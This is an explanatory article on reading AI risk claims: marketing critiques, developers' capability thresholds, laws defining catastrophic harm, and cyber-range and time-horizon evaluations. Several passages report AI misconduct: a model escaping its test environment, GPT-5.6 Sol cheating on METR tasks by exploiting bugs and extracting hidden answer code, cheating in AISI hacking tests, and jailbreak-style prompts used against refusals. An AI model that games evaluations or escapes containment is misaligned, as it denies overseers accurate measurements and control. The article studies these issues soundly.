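When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called its warning about the model "clearly incredible marketing". According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb and will sell them a shelter for $100 million. Altman runs a competitor, so he had his own reasons to criticize Anthropic. His comparison also leaves out that Anthropic let its partners use the model for free at first, though it planned to charge them a high price later.

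Other critics have made the charge more carefully. Michael Serazio, who studies communication at Boston College, makes it in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues that companies hoping for trillion-dollar share sales need investors to think their technology is the most powerful in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could cause human extinction. He thinks such warnings help sell AI whether or not the speaker intends them to. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour similarly argues that AI insiders who warn of extinction are presenting their work as supremely important and in need of unprecedented investment.

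Some critics suspect that the companies want rules their smaller rivals can't meet. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports this argument and the view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI". In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says he thinks many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held", but he also thinks the large US companies are commercially vulnerable. The article also cites a Mozilla estimate that openly downloadable models were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones.

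In *The Big Whine* (2026), the economist Dean Baker asks why executives who fear a catastrophe don't close their companies. He compares them to a fertiliser maker that announces its product causes cancer and keeps producing it by the truckload. One answer is that rivals would build the same systems anyway, so closing one company might not reduce the danger. This may be true, but an executive who didn't believe in the danger could say the same, so the answer is weak evidence that an executive is sincere.

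Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives better evidence that the concern is sincere. He points out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. In a 2024 survey he cites, more than half of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". People without a product to sell can shorten claims too. Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told TVW that the median view in surveys of this kind is about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", which leaves out the possibility that people survive but permanently lose power.

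Alexander's evidence counts heavily against the idea that companies invented the danger to raise their share prices. But it doesn't refute Serazio, who accepts that the risks may be real and argues only that talking about them also sells the product. A survey about human extinction can't show whether a particular model is good at hacking. Readers need tests of the model to judge that, preferably run by people who don't profit from the result.

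### When giving up revenue is evidence

A common reply to the marketing charge is that Anthropic lost money by withholding Mythos. A column in Mint argues that this "has taken real revenue off the table", which suggests that the company believed its own warning. The argument has some force, because refusing to sell a product may be expensive, unlike just calling it dangerous.

Whether a costly act is evidence for a claim depends on whether someone making the claim falsely would also find the act worthwhile. *Cheap Talk* (Dean 2017) explains that costs can keep a signal honest when they differ between types of speaker, so that liars have no reason to send it. Suppose Heron's company would lose $100 million in sales by waiting three months and gain $60 million from the publicity. If Heron is dangerous, waiting would also avoid $80 million in expected damages claims. On these figures, the company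 would come out $40 million ahead by waiting if Heron is dangerous and $40 million behind if it isn't, so waiting would be evidence of danger.

| | Cost of waiting | Benefit of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron is dangerous | $100 million | $140 million | Wait |
| Heron is harmless | $100 million | $60 million | Release |

Here the delay is good evidence that the company thinks Heron is dangerous, because it would have released a model it thought was harmless. If the publicity were worth $150 million, the company would wait whether or not it thought Heron was dangerous, so the delay would not be evidence of danger. The same would be true if the company lacked the computers to serve many customers and could have sold only $30 million of access.

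Small sacrifices don't help much either. Economists use the phrase "burning money" for giving up something of value to make a message more believable. Kartik (2005) proved in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* that as the maximum amount a speaker can burn shrinks to zero, the possible outcomes approach those of cheap talk.

The column in Mint gives no figure for Anthropic's lost revenue. The company may have lacked the capacity to sell Mythos widely, and some sales were probably delayed rather than lost, since Fable 5 followed in June. Anthropic also had a lot to gain, as the column reports talks to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $900 billion. But some of its success came before the warning. Another Mint article reports that annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by the day before the announcement. Because we don't know how much the delay cost Anthropic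 or how much the publicity was worth, the restricted release is only modest evidence of danger.

The article gives a better reason to take the warning seriously: Google joined the defensive programme even though it competes with Anthropic. Google had little to gain from promoting a rival's model, although it did get to use that model on its own software. The article also argues that a company interested only in sales would have hidden the model's escape from a test environment. That is less convincing because, on Serazio's account, the ability to escape makes a model sound more powerful.

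Anthropic has also listed "existential risks to humanity" as a risk factor in the prospectus for its share sale, according to Tom's Hardware. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so a company has more reason to be careful there than in an interview. But investors can sue over a risk that a company left out, so companies also have a reason to include remote ones.

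## Replacing "dangerous" with a defined threshold

ANSI Z535, a family of American standards for safety signs and labels, such as those on machinery, gives three risk words fixed meanings. "Danger" is for a hazard that will kill or seriously injure anyone who doesn't avoid it, "warning" is for one that could do so, and "caution" is for one that could cause a minor or moderate injury. "Danger" therefore differs from "warning" in how likely the harm is, and "warning" differs from "caution" in how severe it is.

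In studies by the psychologist Michael Wogalter and others, lay readers generally rated "danger" as more serious than "warning" or "caution", but often saw little difference between those two. Someone who treats them alike could mistake a risk of death for a risk of a bruise. The definitions still help manufacturers use the words consistently, and they help anyone who looks them up. Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks have much the same strengths and weaknesses.

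### OpenAI's cyber thresholds, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI was still using this version's definition of Critical hacking ability in September 2026. It takes six decisions to get from the vague idea of a dangerous model to one of these labels.

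OpenAI first decided how bad an outcome has to be. It calls a harm severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

The next element is a route from the model to that harm, which OpenAI calls a threat model. In the threat model for Critical hacking ability, someone acting alone uses the model to break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own. The company tracks a field only if it can identify a plausible route like this and people could not already cause the same harm with existing tools. It gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of this baseline. A fixed date helps prevent risk from building up gradually as each developer compares its model only with the last one released.

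OpenAI then asks what a model must be able to do for the route to work. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model can reach Critical in either of two ways:

- With suitable tools and no human help, it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks of every severity level.
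- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

The fourth decision is which tests indicate that a model has the capability. OpenAI uses evaluations to show when a model may have reached a threshold, but its definitions of High and Critical hacking ability don't include a pass mark, so someone has to judge what the results mean.

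OpenAI makes that judgement internally. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the process.

The last decision is which precaution the threshold triggers. Before OpenAI releases a model that reaches High, the model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

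Heron, the invented hacking model, would probably fall short of High. It can break into an old pump controller, but the copy it was tested on in the laboratory had no firewall or operator, so it barely counts as a hardened target. Heron might leave 50,000 people without water for a day, which is also far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A company could truthfully announce that Heron was below its danger threshold even if the town had good reason to replace the controller.

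### Anthropic's weapons and research thresholds

Under Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help more capable groups, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, make new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

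The headline "Anthropic model crosses bioweapons threshold" could refer to either threshold. Crossing CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, would be less surprising. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the policy as requiring the precautions for known weapons in essentially all of the company's future models.

The threshold for AI research is easier to put into numbers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes this threshold as "compressing two years of progress into one". Suppose AI models normally gain 10 points a year on some agreed scale. A gain of 20 points in a year would meet the threshold, provided AI's own contribution to the research caused the acceleration.

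That condition mattered for Mythos Preview, which had improved faster than the previous trend. Anthropic attributed the gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Two analysts could therefore agree on how fast models were improving and still disagree about whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold.

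In November 2026, Anthropic reached two conclusions that seemed to conflict. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the system card for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, with an amended prospectus that Anthropic filed a day later. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the prospectus, it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

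As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the system card covers one model and the prospectus describes where the company expects its research to go. But a reporter with only the system card could write that Anthropic was below its threshold, and one with only the prospectus could write that it was above.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also provided some outside evidence. It found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Strictly, "nearly twice" is just short of two years of progress in one. But the difference is probably smaller than the error in any such estimate, so it would be unwise to put much weight on which side of the threshold the company was on.

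The same article reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days in the blog post that announced the wait. Readers who know that Anthropic crossed a threshold still need to know how it responded and whether it did as much as the company itself thought wise.

### How much harm counts as "severe"

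Lawmakers have also put numbers on the worst harms from AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and defines "catastrophic risk". New York's RAISE Act originally defined "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but lawmakers amended it to follow California's definition closely. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers "systemic risk" but sets no threshold for deaths or damage.

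| Document | Term | People harmed | Financial damage | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | The definition names no particular cause |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident, caused in one of three listed ways |
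| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Much the same as California's |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risk | No figure | No figure | Four risks that every signatory must assess, with risk levels that each company defines |

In each of the first three rows, either the human harm or the financial damage is enough to meet the threshold. An attack that killed 500 people and destroyed $5 billion of property could count as catastrophic under California's law but would fall well short of severe harm in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI says it also guards against lesser harms, and that it set a high bar so the worst risks would get enough attention. A reader told only that a model poses no risk of "severe harm" might not realize how much harm the term excludes.

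The cause of the harm matters too. California's three categories are expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a model's escape from the control of its developer or user; and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight". If a criminal directed Heron at every step of an attack, the attack might not fit the third category, even if it killed many people.

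A numerical definition can also determine which risks a company tracks. The first version of OpenAI's framework, in December 2023, included persuasion alongside hacking and weapons. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* describes how OpenAI dropped persuasion from the April 2025 version, which defined severe harm, on the grounds that such risks did not fit a framework for preventing harm of that kind. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse, but it published no thresholds for these.

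In May 2026 OpenAI covered much of the same risk again, under the name "harmful manipulation", in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in response to Californian and European law. Future of Being Human found little evidence that manipulation had suddenly become more likely in the meantime. A threshold that requires thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage will tend to exclude a distorted election, however much voters care about it, because any deaths it causes are hard to count.

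### Why the definitions still need judgement

The thresholds still contain vague words. OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires "meaningful" help for a novice, and both of Anthropic's weapons thresholds depend on "significantly" helping someone. If a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1% to 2%, it doubles the chance but adds only one percentage point, so readers could disagree about whether the help is significant. OpenAI's Critical hacking threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, which could mean five or fifty.

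Developers leave room for judgement partly because many of the disasters they want to prevent have never happened, so they have no accident records to help them choose an exact cutoff. OpenAI notes that new risks may need significant safeguards even when there are no past cases to learn from. The company Cohere excludes some risks from its framework because it considers studies of their likelihood too immature.

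A fixed pass mark could also fail for technical reasons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from more recent flaws. If its framework had defined Critical as a score of 90% on the original test, Astra might have crossed the threshold partly by remembering answers.

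A more general measure also has problems. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has proposed shared industry thresholds based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become better at hacking without getting any closer to the threshold. OpenAI's published scores also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

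These are good reasons not to rely on a single test score, but weaker reasons to leave the precautions vague. A company that is unsure whether its model is Critical can still state in advance what it will do if it is.

### From "treated as High" to "Critical"

A company can take the precautions tied to a threshold without concluding that its model has reached it. OpenAI describes a model it released in February 2026 as the first it had "treated as High" in cybersecurity. Changing that to "found to be High" would misreport a decision to be careful as a conclusion about the model.

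Suppose a company uses High safeguards whenever it sees at least a 20% chance that a model is above the High threshold. If it treats ten models as High and the chance is exactly 20% for each, about two of them will be above the threshold on average. A newspaper that called all ten "high-capability models" would be wrong in roughly eight cases. The policy could still be sensible, because protecting a weaker model unnecessarily may do much less harm than releasing a stronger one without protection.

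This kind of precaution is easy to misreport. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels of cybersecurity capability". Axios reported this under the headline *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), which presented a planning assumption as a prediction and a capability as a risk. The article quotes OpenAI's original sentence, and Axios had some grounds for "likely" because OpenAI also expected its models to keep improving at hacking. But "high cybersecurity risk" suggests that serious attacks are probable, whereas OpenAI's High level describes only what a model can do.

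The description of Astra changed more than once in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after preliminary tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all uses in which the model acted on its own.

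Some early reports kept the uncertainty. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted "we cannot rule out", and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) put "potential" in its headline.

By 18 August OpenAI was using different words for the same conclusion. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that on 7 August it had "determined that Astra may have critical cyber capabilities". "Determined" makes this sound like a finding, although OpenAI had established only a possibility. The summary accompanying Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes Astra as having "neared" the threshold. That implies Astra had not crossed it, which OpenAI did not yet know.

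On 1 September, OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion in *Path to Astra*: "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". Experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) accurately described Astra as the first model that OpenAI had designated as reaching its "Critical" capability threshold. The quotation marks and the word "capability" show that this is OpenAI's own term, but readers still have to look up what it means.

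OpenAI describes its Critical threshold more loosely to general readers than in its formal definition. The company wrote that Astra could, given suitable tools and access, discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". The formal definition requires attacks of all severity levels on critical systems, with no human intervention. If a person guided the model at two steps out of ten, that would fit the plain wording on human involvement but not the formal one. OpenAI may well have applied the formal definition, since it published that too, but a reader who saw only the plain version would misunderstand the threshold.

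The post also does not fully explain OpenAI's judgement. A browser and an operating system are important targets, but OpenAI did not say how many systems count as "many" or whether its experts had tried other kinds of system. Its conclusion may still be right, and a developer that is unsure has good reason to choose the stricter label.

OpenAI released Astra two days after calling it Critical. The framework allows a release once safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and OpenAI said Astra's did. It had strengthened the model's refusals, added monitoring and limited the most advanced hacking functions to a group of testers. Anyone who took "Critical" to mean too dangerous to release would have thought the company was ignoring its own rules.

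It is harder to judge whether those safeguards were sufficient. On OpenAI's own tests, which used prompts designed to get around the model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but Astra still failed to refuse about 1 in 12 requests before any other safeguard applied. OpenAI's framework had not set a pass mark for refusals, so a reader can't tell whether 91.5% was comfortably enough, barely enough, or enough only with the other safeguards.

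### What the frameworks commit companies to

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, compared the frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They drew up 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. The researchers scored each company on each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and two colleagues who had not done the initial scoring checked the results for consistency.

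Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI just behind at 33%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so many companies could improve a good deal without inventing new commitments.

These scores measure written promises, so a company would do well if it promised a lot and ignored it, and badly if it was careful in practice but published little. Scoring also took some judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third of the 12 companies with 24%. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was too generous.

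The most important finding for readers of AI news is that none of the 12 companies stated its risk tolerance, the largest probability of a given harm that it would accept. OpenAI got 10% on that criterion for giving figures for severe harm, but no more because it had not said what probability of that harm would be unacceptable. Two companies could both promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of thousands of deaths when one means a 1 in 100 chance per year and the other means 1 in a million.

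The researchers found similar gaps in the safeguard commitments. No company specified a measurable target, such as keeping the success rate of attempts to get around its filters below 1%. They also found that OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses allowing them to consider what competitors were doing when deciding whether safeguards were adequate. A fixed baseline for capabilities doesn't help much if a company can weaken the required precautions whenever a rival weakens its own.

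### When companies move their thresholds

The SaferAI assessment covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced soon afterwards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described that policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy had defined capability levels and the precautions each one required. Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate precautions in place before a model reached the next level.

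Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed this substantially. According to thezvi, Anthropic now promises to make a strong argument that its models are safe, instead of promising specific precautions at each level as it once did. It commits to holding back for safety only if it is ahead of its competitors. Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe.

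That could be true. If a careful company stops and three careless ones don't, the careful company loses its influence over the technology and the danger remains. But outsiders can check a promise to pause at a defined level more easily than a promise to argue well. thezvi objects that a company can always find a safety argument that convinces it if the release matters enough. Anthropic later clarified in version 3.1 that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but the policy doesn't oblige it to.

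The new version also stopped checking models for hacking ability, thezvi reports. This helps explain why Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview in April over its hacking skills and still write that its safety policy had not required the decision.

xAI made a different kind of change. SaferAI's researchers found that its draft framework had included specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed them for this reason, but anyone who had relied on the draft would have expected a response to Grok 4 that the final version no longer required.

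The law may give companies another reason to keep their commitments vague. Under SB 53, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to pause at a score of 80% and continues at 81% has obviously broken its promise, so it is much easier to fine than one that promises to take "appropriate" measures.

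Developers also revise thresholds for good reasons, such as discovering that a test no longer measures what they thought it did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0 took effect. A report that a model is "below Anthropic's threshold" therefore needs to give the policy version, because the same model might be above the threshold in an earlier version, or a later version might have no threshold for that danger.

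## Naming the capability and the conditions of the test

"Heron can hack water systems" is more specific than "Heron is dangerous", but it is still too broad, because the company tested Heron on only one old type of pump controller. Suppose the company also switched off Heron's filter for the test and gave its previous model the same task. The company could then write: "With its filter off and no human help, Heron broke into a laboratory copy of an old pump controller in 8 of 10 attempts. The copy had no firewall and no operator watching. Our previous model succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts."

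That version has six parts, and changing any of them would change what a reader should conclude:

- The task is breaking into one old controller, which is much narrower than "water systems".
- The comparison is with the company's previous model. A comparison with a skilled person, or with a novice using a search engine, would answer a different question.
- The tools and safeguards matter because Heron might have refused the task with its filter on.
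- The number of attempts affects how much luck could have influenced the score.
- The success rate separates a model that usually works from one that worked once.
- The resemblance to real conditions is poor here without a firewall or an operator.

Evaluators sometimes name both the capability and the test conditions. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In it, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. AISI said the estimate held for its own set-up, for tasks like those in its collection, and for a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and the limit caps how much work the model can do.) A headline has no room for all these details, but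 a reporter who knows them can choose which to leave out.

### The 32-step network attack

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. A model has to complete 32 steps to take it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The testers directed the model to attack, gave it access to the network and allowed it 100 million tokens per attempt. In May, they tested a newer version of the model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

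It is tempting to write that the model had become twice as good at hacking in a month. But ten attempts are few, and a model that succeeds 45% of the time could easily finish three of one set of ten and six of another. A confidence interval shows roughly which underlying success rates are compatible with a result. One that works reasonably well for small samples is the Wilson interval, which for a success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ attempts is

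$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

At the usual 95% confidence level, $z$ is 1.96. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the formula gives

$$\frac{0.492\pm0.343}{1.384},\quad\text{or about 11\% to 60\%}$$

For 6 in 10, the interval is about 31% to 83%, which overlaps a great deal with the interval for 3 in 10. Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to compare them directly. If the two versions were equally good and finished nine of the 20 attempts between them, luck would produce a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time.

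Even so, the improvement was probably real. AISI found that the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither the earlier version nor any other model had ever finished it. Together, the two results are better evidence of progress than the rise from 3 to 6 alone, though they still don't show how large the progress was.

Small counts can also mislead people who compare rival companies' models, because a difference of one success in ten attempts is too small to rank two models. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. AISI's May post reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, level with the first version of Mythos Preview and well behind the second.

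AISI also reported that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in April, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A reporter could accurately write that the model completed 69% of the attack on average, or that it failed to complete the attack 70% of the time. The average is better for tracking progress because it includes how far the failed attempts got. The failure rate matters more to a company that wants to know whether an intruder would take over its whole network.

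The intervals cover only chance variation between repeated attempts at one network, not the difference between that network and a real one, which more attempts would not reduce. According to AISI, the main differences were that The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts, and it started with access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone had gained access, but AISI could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

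The missing defenders also affect what a 30% success rate means. If failed attempts cost nothing and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times will succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1-0.7^{10}\approx97\%$$

Even at 11%, the bottom of the interval, the figure is about 69%. But an attacker may get only one attempt if the first failure alerts a security team that shuts them out. The same test score could therefore mean near-certain success against one company and a 30% chance against another.

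### A harder network in December

These results were soon out of date. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range so far. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

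The table gives the results on both ranges with 95% Wilson intervals calculated from the counts.

| Range and date of report | Model | Runs solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones, May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| The Last Ones, May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
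| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

Luck can't plausibly explain the difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is much stronger evidence of progress than the change between April and May. A claim based on it still needs to state the test conditions. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI disabled the models' safeguards for the test. The network's computers had automatic protection, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, used no cloud services and had no real users.

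A mistake in the set-up also helped the models. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) explains that AISI gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended, although they still had no passwords. The claim "AI breaks into a hardened network from outside" would therefore overstate the result. AISI plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network separately.

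One difference may have made the test harder than real life. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. A reporter who quotes only one of these statements could make him sound more relaxed or more alarmed than he was.

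Some coverage described the test conditions misleadingly. Mathur called Zero Energy a simulated attack on a "small, weakly defended" network. AISI had used that description for an earlier test, The Last Ones, so his readers could have thought Zero Energy was much easier than it was. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the time of a single fast run, which cost about $50. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as the article reports further down. An attacker would have to plan for something closer to the median, though even $168 is very little to pay for such an attack.

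### How the scoring rule changes the answer

Evaluators have to decide what counts as a success, and that decision can matter more than the model's performance. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, so a 10-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for 10 hours without stopping, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

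GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
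|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure is reasonable because the model hasn't done the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly. Leaving these attempts out avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes makes sense only to someone who cares about the result and not how the model got it, as a criminal might but an employer usually wouldn't.

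The choice also affects how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. A headline giving any one of the figures would have reported METR's calculations accurately but misrepresented its conclusion.

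This problem affects more than one model and more than one evaluator. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. A test report should therefore give the scoring rule and, where the choice of rule makes a big difference, the results under the alternative rules.

A time horizon also depends on the success rate the tester chooses. Suppose Heron completes 80% of the hacking tasks that take an expert 30 minutes, 50% of those that take 2 hours and 20% of those that take 8 hours. Its time horizon is 2 hours at a 50% success rate but only 30 minutes at 80%. A rival with a horizon of 1 hour at 80% has twice Heron's horizon at that success rate, but a reader who compares that 1 hour with Heron's 2 hours might think Heron is the better hacker.

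The right bar depends on the purpose. A 50% success rate is enough for a thief who can retry unnoticed, since three independent attempts would give an 87.5% chance of at least one success. A waterworks that wants Heron to repair its software and can't tolerate a bad repair would need a rate much higher than 80%.

Test results also depend on how much computing a model is allowed to use. AISI gives models 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures time horizons, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. It keeps the limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, and because recent models succeed too often without it for AISI to calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of AISI's six longest tasks within the limit, and at the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit. A constant limit is useful for following a trend, but results without one are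 more relevant to the risk from a well-funded attacker.

### What a model knows and what people can do with it

Many tests measure only what a model writes. To measure uplift (the help a model adds), researchers need people to attempt the task.

In biology, the answers can differ widely. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI found that AI models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. That effect is large, but it was measured on written plans. A sound plan can still fail if the person carrying it out contaminates the samples or doesn't notice that an early step has gone wrong.

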